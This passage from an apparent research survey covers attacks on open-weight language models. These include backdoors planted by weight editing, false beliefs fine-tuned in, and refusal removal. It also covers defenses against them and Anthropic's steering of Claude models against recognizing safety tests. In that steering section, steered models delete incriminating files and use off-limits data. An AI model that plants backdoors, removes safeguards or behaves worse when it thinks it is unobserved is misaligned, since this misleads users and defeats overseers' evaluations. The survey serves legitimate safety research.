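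Fine-tuning produced the same backdoor but took much longer and damaged the models more. Half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, however, which may have made the damage worse. Even the least damaging of the three fine-tuning methods that Li and colleagues tried lowered GPT-2 XL's score on the unrelated questions by about 7 points and GPT-J's by about 12.

Without the trigger, the edited models classified reviews about as well as before. For GPT-2 XL, this result means little when the prompt contained no examples, because the unedited model was right only 57.8% of the time on a choice between two labels. The evidence is better when the prompt included a few examples, because accuracy was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

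The backdoors also survived fine-tuning on the full set of clean reviews, after which the trigger still worked 100% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 89% on GPT-J. This is plausible because clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct the response to the trigger. Both models are small and date from 2021 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

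### Making a false fact hold up in conversation

A user who doubts an answer may argue with the model or ask it to check its reasoning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted facts survive such challenges in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The three methods were the most convincing of 20 system prompts, a weight edit, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of generated documents written as if the claim were true.

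The weight edit did poorly throughout. A model might repeat the edited statement but fail to use it in a related task, such as writing a recipe after an edit to the usual baking temperature. The method was at some disadvantage because it handles single statements, so the researchers had to break a detailed story into many of them.

The system prompt got the model to apply the false claims in related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. After fine-tuning on the documents, the model usually kept to the claims, even when told that it had been trained on something false or when a second model argued against them for four turns. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

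Fine-tuning seems to be more dangerous than knowledge editing for planting a durable false belief, though it takes far more preparation. Knowledge editing may still be enough to mislead users who ask a question once and accept the answer.

### Whether edits last

Making many knowledge edits can break a model, though newer methods tolerate more edits than earlier ones did. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most of the methods it tested failed badly beyond 5,000 edits, while its own still worked at 10,000. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that methods that ignore earlier edits damage a model within a few hundred edits, while the best ones preserve its general language ability after 10,000. The limit hardly protects against an attacker who wants to plant one false fact, as in PoisonGPT.

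Later training is a more serious obstacle, since people often fine-tune the models they download. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how well edits survived across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. In one set of tests, fine-tuning all the weights on general reasoning questions unrelated to the edits reduced the edits' success rate by an average of 4.5% in GPT-J, 35% in GPT-2 XL and 74% in Llama 2 7B. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lose edited facts more readily than facts they already knew.

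Fine-tuning can erase a false edit without restoring the correct fact. In one case, the model's original answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked was Paris. An edit changed it to Philadelphia, and later fine-tuning changed it to London.

Cheng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the layers that contained the edits. With 100 edits in Llama 2, this lowered the edits' success rate from 96% to 66%, while fine-tuning every layer left it at 98%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers also made the model worse at its new task, and a defender would have to know which layers to train. The size of the advantage is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports that fine-tuning every layer in a similar setup greatly reduced the success rate.

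### Detecting and reversing edits

An edit has to make one answer very prominent in the weights, which can leave a recognizable pattern. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this pattern to identify the planted answer without the original weight matrix or knowledge of which question the attacker had targeted. To reverse an edit, they split the altered matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by strength, and removed the strongest few. The table gives percentages, using the best reversal setting for each model.

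| Model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Both methods did worst on Qwen 2.5, the newest of the four models. The main tests also covered single edits made with two closely related methods. To identify the planted answers, Youssef and colleagues first trained each model on 600 examples of edited matrices. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker made the edit may not have suitable examples. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found more generally that detectors recognized familiar kinds of edits with high accuracy but did not generalize well to unfamiliar ones.

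A downloaded model may contain useful corrections alongside a harmful edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports a method that can reverse chosen edits and keep the rest, which helps once a defender knows which edits are harmful.

Changes to a model are easier to detect for someone who can compare its weights before and after. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the difference can reveal what an editor changed, and suggests that auditors could use this to check whether an update does only what its maker claims. However, the paper also introduces a way to disguise the difference. This method is meant to protect private information that a developer has edited out of a model, but a malicious editor could use it too.

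### Proving where a model came from

A digital signature lets a user check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, without having to recognize the edit itself. Changing even one weight would make the check fail. But this only helps if the user knows whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed it as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. A signature also can't show what a publisher did to the model before signing it.

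Huynh and Hardouin therefore called for cryptographic proof that particular weights came from particular training data and code. Publishing the data and code isn't enough, they argued, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and repeating the training would often cost too much. They announced a tool to create such proofs but gave no test results.

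A proof of this kind would expose an undeclared edit like the one in PoisonGPT. But if the declared training data included false documents like those in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the proof would still be valid, and someone would have to read the data to find them.

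## Testing altered versions of a model before release: gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4.5

A developer can also alter its model before release to find out what other people could do with it or whether ordinary safety tests have missed something. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the weights in August 2025. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model, to make it less likely to recognize a safety test. Neither company compared its altered model with the best jailbreak prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much altering a model helps with misuse compared with prompting.

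### A worst-case version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this rate is a poor guide to what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

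OpenAI used reinforcement learning to further train the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. OpenAI then made one version that specialized in biology and could search the web, and another that specialized in hacking challenges. It did not release any of these versions.

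The table compares the biology version with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
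| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Too close to call against all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. The comparison therefore approximates uplift across models, which is what an attacker gains by tampering with an open model instead of prompting a hosted one. On three of the four tests, this uplift was negative, but only for an attacker who could get past all of o3's safeguards. An attacker who couldn't might do better with the altered gpt-oss.

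Wallace and colleagues also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. The altered model beat an approximate expert score of 20% on the long answers, but on ProtocolQA it scored below the 54% of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing. An attacker can connect a model to a browser without changing its weights, although the training may have taught this model to search better. The effect of ending refusals is also hard to compare with prompting. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get around other models' refusals on this test, but reported the score of zero for their own model.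 The rise from zero is therefore a gain over plain requests, and a jailbreak prompt might have produced some of it.

The hacking results are easier to interpret because the original model never refused those tests. Training on 264 challenges raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3's. Without hints, every model failed every attempt in five simulated networks. Other methods of improving performance, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most 4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

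This gain was small, whereas LoRA nearly doubled the score of much smaller models in Isaac and Gervais's security test. Their scoring counted the concepts an answer mentioned, while these challenges give credit only for retrieving hidden text. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. It had already been trained extensively on tasks of that kind, which may be why more hacking practice added so little.

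### Marginal risk and the release decision

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a High model is one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

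The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. In terms of test scores, a rough measure is

marginal risk ≈ S(new model, altered) − S(best available alternative)

where S is again the share of tasks completed. Suppose the best available model completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks and the altered new one completes 43%. The release adds 3 points, even if 43% is already a dangerous level. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, the baseline for the next release is then 43%. Five releases that each added 3 points would raise it from 40% to 55%, and every developer along the way could correctly describe its own contribution as small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk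 as well.

Their estimate of marginal risk is probably too high, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss. In the invented example, if fine-tuning would also have raised the older model from 40% to 44%, the new one would add nothing. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They found one sign that more biology text might not help much. OpenAI had cut some biology material by about half when training gpt-oss, yet without refusals the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut.

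The researchers conclude that gpt-oss added a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. That seems a fair reading of the scores, but OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. SecureBio's involvement gives the biology results some outside support, which the hacking results lack.

In the August 2026 version of their review, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They checked the documentation for widely downloaded language models from ten organizations. Six of them at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing for tampering. The survey covers models released up to October 2025, so it is not good evidence about newer ones such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Developers may also have run tests they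 did not publish.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing tests

Anthropic had a different worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was that it might behave worse with real users than in safety tests. During the tests, the model often said that it seemed to be in one, and models that say this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception. Ignoring the conversations in which it mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

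The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an investigation that used steering. Anthropic's researchers first compared the model's activations with those of an earlier version from the same training process. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become much more active on safety tests.

They then prepared 14 steering vectors. Ten were features found by sparse autoencoders, such as one for fictional content and one for living in a simulation. They made the other four by taking descriptions of opposite situations, such as a real scenario and a fictional one, and subtracting the activations for one from the activations for the other. If a vector points from "real" toward "fictional", steering in the opposite direction should make the model treat its situation as more real.

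The main test used 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table compares this test with two other sets of scenarios. The figures for the steered model show the range across vectors.

| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
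|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | 0% to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

All the vectors made the model less likely to mention a test in the main scenarios, but most raised the rate of harmful actions to only 1–5%, or not at all. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features and saw no harmful actions, so the rise isn't something that any disturbance of that size would cause. However, the random features matched only the sparse-autoencoder vectors in size. The researchers did not standardize the size of the other four vectors, so the control is weaker evidence for those.

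The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest makes a chance result more likely. With 100 scenarios, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. That range excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether the steered model was really safer than Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence most strongly suggests that something these vectors represent, possibly awareness of being tested, helped keep the model well behaved in some tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors could also represent something about ethical behavior, although the contrasting descriptions did not mention it. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the discussion that normally comes before such an action.

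The 8% figure comes from artificial scenarios that were designed to tempt the model and were similar to ones Anthropic had used in training, so it does not estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering may also have put the model in internal states that no prompt produces, as the theorems by Mishra and colleagues suggest. The experiment did not test whether a prompt that made the scenarios seem more real would have had the same effect.

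Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer conversations, in which another model made up situations to draw out bad behavior. Some vectors increased harmful behavior by much more than random features did, though never above the levels of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. In one case, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked as off limits, while the steered model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. The increases mostly involved going along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was strategically deceiving its testers.

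*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project in which outside researchers trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers could use models like these to test how well steering works, much as they use password-locked models to study hidden skills.

### Steering in later Claude system cards

Anthropic used the method again on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, and described its techniques for examining the inside of a model as practical tools. Steering the model to be less aware that it was being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

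Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or it might recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In that case, it would also consider this with a real malicious user, and steering would remove a working safeguard. thezvi says it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. He also notes that steering made the model mention tests less often but, by at least some measures, had little effect on awareness it did not state.

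For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered against representations of being tested, being monitored and pretending to be aligned. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne reports that the model again became more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. He also describes a chart of six steering conditions, in which those with more test awareness tended to have more misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5's longer conversations had shown the opposite, with more misbehavior tending to accompany less talk of tests. If his description is accurate, steering must have affected the model's behavior in some way other than by reducing its awareness.

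The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also examines the model's internals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior, but the company considers the trend worth watching. If it continues, ordinary prompt tests will become less informative about how a model treats real users, and developers will have more reason to examine its internals.

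These experiments are relevant to misuse because the most consistent effect, across three models, was that the models cooperated more with harmful requests. A company that tested only with prompts might slightly underestimate how often its hosted model would help a malicious user.

### TamperBench as a common standard

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own tests, so their results are hard to compare with anyone else's. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard procedure for testing open-weight models. They applied nine attacks to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six of the attacks fine-tuned a model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless ones, and one disturbed its internal representations while it ran.

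For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1). Versions that lost more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were excluded. When Hossain and colleagues dropped that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% for the original model. A developer who looked only at compliance would have rated that version the most dangerous, although it had lost most of its ability.

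With the condition in place, at least one attack raised every model above 0.74. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompting techniques, had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but its average was only 0.02 above that of ordinary full fine-tuning. Disturbing the internal representations worked less well on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened safeguards, so people can weaken them by accident.

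A high score after tampering doesn't always mean the tampering had a large effect. Mistral 7B's chat model reached 0.90, one of the highest results, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering. Some larger models were just as vulnerable as small ones. In a separate test with LoRA, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses against tampering or jailbreaks. Of these defenses, only TAR clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12. As in the biology tests by Che and colleagues, it also made the model much less capable. The TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

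Sampling error makes the 10% limit inexact. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, while the limit allows a loss of only 4.5 points. In a search of 40 versions, some that have lost more than 10% of their ability may qualify by chance.

The nine attacks also leave out the direct weight edit against refusal and every attack that uses only prompts, so TamperBench can't measure comparative uplift. It measures how easily an attacker can remove a model's refusals and how convincing the replies then are, but unlike OpenAI's test, it doesn't measure whether the model could then help with a biological weapon. A developer would need both kinds of test. Casper, who also worked on TamperBench, and colleagues believe that no set of tests yet covers the full range of tampering.

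### From test scores to people

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what novices can do with a model's help, but its tests measured only the model's own performance. Wallace and colleagues describe most of these tests as harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in the process. A model may correctly diagnose a failed experiment while a novice who reads its answer still can't carry out the work.

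Controlled trials can test this directly. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages correspond to roughly four and five people.

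The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but so few finished that it could easily have missed an effect. By a standard calculation, the true difference could range from about 9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6 in favor of the AI group. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

The trial did not measure comparative uplift, and no published trial seems to have compared novices using an altered model with novices using the original model with the best available jailbreak prompts. The gpt-oss scores suggest that the two groups might perform similarly in hacking, where there were no refusals to remove, but differ more in biology if the jailbreaks worked poorly.

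The designers of such a trial would have to decide who alters the model. Wallace and colleagues point out that some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Giving the novices a model that someone else had already altered would be more realistic, since that is probably how they would get one.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a chapter on the most capable models. Under it, developers should draw out a model's abilities as fully as realistic misusers could, for example by fine-tuning it. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model would be hard to reconcile with this. Under the code, developers should also reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, and steering against test awareness could help with this. The code sets no single pass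 mark, and developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary draft guidance on misuse of powerful models. The agency advises developers to assess the risk of misuse before they deploy a model, with particular emphasis on the release of weights.

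## Training a model to keep its safeguards when it is altered

A developer that finds an altered version of its model dangerous can keep the weights private, or it can try to train the model so that altering it achieves less. Most methods for the second option make an attack part of the training. The developer simulates the attack, measures how the model behaves under it, and adjusts the weights to improve that behavior:

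loss = harm(attack(θ)) + λ · change(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The first term measures how harmful the model is under the simulated attack, and the second measures how far its ordinary behavior has moved from the original. λ sets the balance between them. The simulated attack can be a change to activations or a short round of fine-tuning. This training mainly prepares a model for attacks that resemble the simulated ones, so most disputes about these defenses concern how well they work against other attacks.

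### Circuit breakers

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline a request, but does little to stop it from finishing a harmful answer once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to break down while writing a harmful answer. They reasoned that the internal states behind such an answer don't depend on which attack led to it, so disrupting those states should work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, without simulating any particular attack in training.

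The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations, plus examples of correct refusals for models that already refuse well. Such models rarely enter a harmful state when they see a harmful request, so Zou and colleagues left out some of the requests and showed the model only the answers. The loss has two parts:

rerouting = max(0, cos(a(h), a′(h)))

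retention = ‖a(o) − a′(o)‖

Here h is harmful text, o is ordinary text, a is the original model's activation, a′ is the activation of the model in training, and cos is cosine similarity. The retention part keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The rerouting part turns activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction.

Suppose the original model has the activation (2, 1) partway through a harmful answer. If the model in training has (1, 2) at the same point, the cosine similarity is 0.8, and training continues to lower it. At (−1, 2) the similarity is 0, and so is the rerouting loss. Only the rerouting loss has weight at the start of training, but by the end the two parts of the loss are weighted equally. RMU, the unlearning method, instead pushes activations toward one fixed direction, but its loss failed to converge when Zou and colleagues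 tried it in this setting.

The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests on which attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Automated rewriting | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| String search | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Opening words of the reply supplied | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Trained inputs that need not be real words | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering against refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 |
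| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Steering beat the best text attack by about 6 points before the training and by about 1 point afterwards, so the defense worked about equally well against both. The model's general ability hardly changed, with a score for knowledge and reasoning falling from 68.8 to 68.3, but it refused 6.2% of a set of ordinary user conversations, up from 2.2%. Protection also depended on which harms the training examples covered. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, the model resisted requests in that category well, but training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms.

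Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, object that circuit breakers tend to make a model write gibberish where a clear refusal would be more useful. A more serious concern for misuse is that the protection may not survive a determined attacker who has the weights. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack that trains the model's inputs directly and succeeded 100% of the time, whereas the original test had put the success rate of this kind of attack below 10% on Llama. Schwinn acknowledges that the result might not carry over easily to realistic attacks. Anyone with the weights could run this attack, but a user of a hosted model couldn't.

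Other kinds of tampering have also defeated circuit breakers. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model with circuit breakers withstood the removal of one refusal direction but not of several. In the study by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered most of the biology knowledge that circuit breakers had suppressed. Circuit breakers therefore look like a much stronger defense for hosted models than for open ones.

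### Refusing without the refusal direction

Earlier work had found, using one adversarial suffix on one small model, that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of prompt attack on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four moved activations away from refusal, far more consistently than chance would explain. When the researchers restored the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is much better evidence that prompt attacks and refusal removal share a mechanism.

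It also suggested a cheap way to train against jailbreaks. Searching for a new jailbreak at every training step takes a lot of computing power, whereas removing a direction takes very little. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction on a random share of the harmful requests while the model learns to refuse them:

loss = p · L(refuse, direction removed) + (1 − p) · L(refuse) + L(help)

L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives the desired reply, and p is the share of harmful requests on which the refusal direction is missing. The last term covers harmless requests, which the model should still answer. Because training moves the refusal direction, Yu and colleagues recalculated it regularly. A model trained this way has to learn to recognize harmful requests by signs other than this direction.

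The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three automated judges. "Best prompt" is the most successful of the four prompt attacks.

| Model | Best prompt, before | Refusal removal, before | Best prompt, after | Refusal removal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.9 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 85.6 | 28.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4 | 92.8 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

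Before ReFAT training, removing refusal beat the best prompt by 23, 8 and 31 points on the three models. After the training, removing refusal did worse than the best prompt on Llama and Mistral, and its lead on Gemma shrank to 7 points. General knowledge scores changed by less than a point.

Extra refusal training explains only part of the improvement. Training on the same examples with the direction left in place lowered the success rate of refusal removal to 50.8% on Llama, 70.0% on Mistral and 44.2% on Gemma. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations in other ways, lowered it to 45.0% on Llama.

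Some string searches still got past the Llama trained with ReFAT by making it answer in Italian or slang, perhaps because the researchers had calculated the refusal direction from standard English. The researchers also tested the model against the same kind of removal it had trained on, and did not test it against fine-tuning.

Xie and colleagues developed a similar method, DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. They also trained the model to refuse even after its reply had begun with harmful text. Recalculating the direction during training made the training unstable in their tests, so they calculated it only once. They report that the method reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, which would turn a success rate of 60% into 3%. They too excluded fine-tuning.

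### Making refusal harder to find

ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave the refusal direction in the model but train the model to refuse even when an attacker removes it. Other defenses make the direction less useful to an attacker who tries to calculate it.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and nearly identical. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, declined the request and explained why. They then edited the original and fine-tuned models to remove refusal and tested them on 550 harmful questions. The table gives percentages.

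| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after edit | Longer refusals, before → after edit | Coherent replies after edit, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 |

The edit lowered refusal by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 points in the retrained ones. It also did more damage to the retrained models, lowering the retrained Llama's general knowledge score from 46.4% to 41.8%, compared with a drop from 47.5% to 46.8% in the original. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities, so an attacker who removed it would also weaken some of those abilities.

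The refusal figures may be too high, because a judge that only labels replies safe or unsafe can count garbled text as safe, and about 11% of the edited Llama's replies were incoherent. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on the same number of short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from extra refusal training. In tests of ReFAT, that training alone more than halved the success of refusal removal on Gemma but barely helped on Llama.

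*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defense that distorts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It rewrites a small number of the model's least important internal units so that a harmful request produces a large extra signal, the decoy, at right angles to that direction. The decoy dominates the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so an attacker who removes that difference mostly removes the decoy. The other weights stay the same, and one run of the optimization takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

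On Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the success rate of ordinary refusal removal from 85% to 1.8%, and that of an automated search over many possible weight edits from 88.7% to 18%. An attacker who knew about the decoys and adapted to them succeeded up to 65% of the time. The best defense that required retraining the model held the same kind of attacker to 58%, so the decoys offered similar protection without retraining, though both defenses failed more than half the time against such attackers.

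Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and can't get a copy of it from before the defense was added. The second assumption fails if the original weights are already public, as they are for the Llama model in their tests. To protect a model, a developer would have to add the decoys before its first release.

Brugere and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan Chase, try to take away the difference that attackers measure. Their method, INSEP, fine-tunes the model to reduce its separability, defined as

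d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where each m is the average reading along the estimated refusal direction, and each v is the variance of those readings. In the two-number model, harmful requests had an average reading of 1.64 and harmless ones 0.64. If both variances are 0.05, d is 1² / 0.1, or 10. If training moves the averages to 1.2 and 1.0, d falls to 0.4, and the readings for the two groups largely overlap. Other parts of the training loss require the model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it has to tell them apart in some way that this direction doesn't capture.

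INSEP's evaluation is unusually broad, comparing seven defenses, including ReFAT and circuit breakers, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edit the weights to stop refusals, and the fifth supplies the opening words of the reply. The scoring covers coherence, directness, unnecessary refusals and general knowledge as well as harm, because a model that writes gibberish would otherwise look safe. INSEP had the best average score, but its own developers designed the comparison. The comparison did not include the decoy directions or the longer refusals, and none of the attacks used fine-tuning.

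### False answers after refusal removal

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that an attacker will remove a model's refusals, and trains the model to give fluent answers with a critical error once that happens. The unaltered model still refuses and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them, which can take substantial resources.

The method simulates refusal removal during training and rewards false answers only in that state. Russinovich first tested the idea with a harmless marker phrase on Qwen3-14B. The trained model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its replies when unaltered and in 99.98% when its refusals were removed. The simulation ties the behavior to the altered state, since training without it reversed the pattern, with the phrase appearing in 78.31% of replies from the unaltered model and 0.14% from the altered one.

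He then trained eight models to give false answers to requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the success criteria he had registered in advance. After their refusals were removed, an automated judge found that 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of edit. The increase is the better measure of the defense, because undefended models also make mistakes.

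An attacker can get around some of the errors by asking the same question many times. Combining 64 answers from Qwen3-14B produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests, or 41.7% if the attacker could also check each element of those answers. Repeated sampling recovered considerably more from some other models. Russinovich excludes attackers who already have a reliable source of correct answers. The defense also fails if an unprotected version of the model is public.

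The false answers don't appear when someone jailbreaks the unaltered model with a prompt, because training preserves the unaltered model's original behavior. The defense can therefore make refusal removal less useful than a working jailbreak prompt, which makes the comparative uplift negative, but it doesn't make the prompt less useful. It would help most against an attacker whose prompts don't work.

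Deliberately wrong instructions could also be dangerous, since an error in a chemical procedure might injure the person following it or people nearby. Russinovich says safe use would require closer supervision of the false content than he achieved. Researchers who remove refusals for legitimate reasons would get the same false answers.

### Training against fine-tuning

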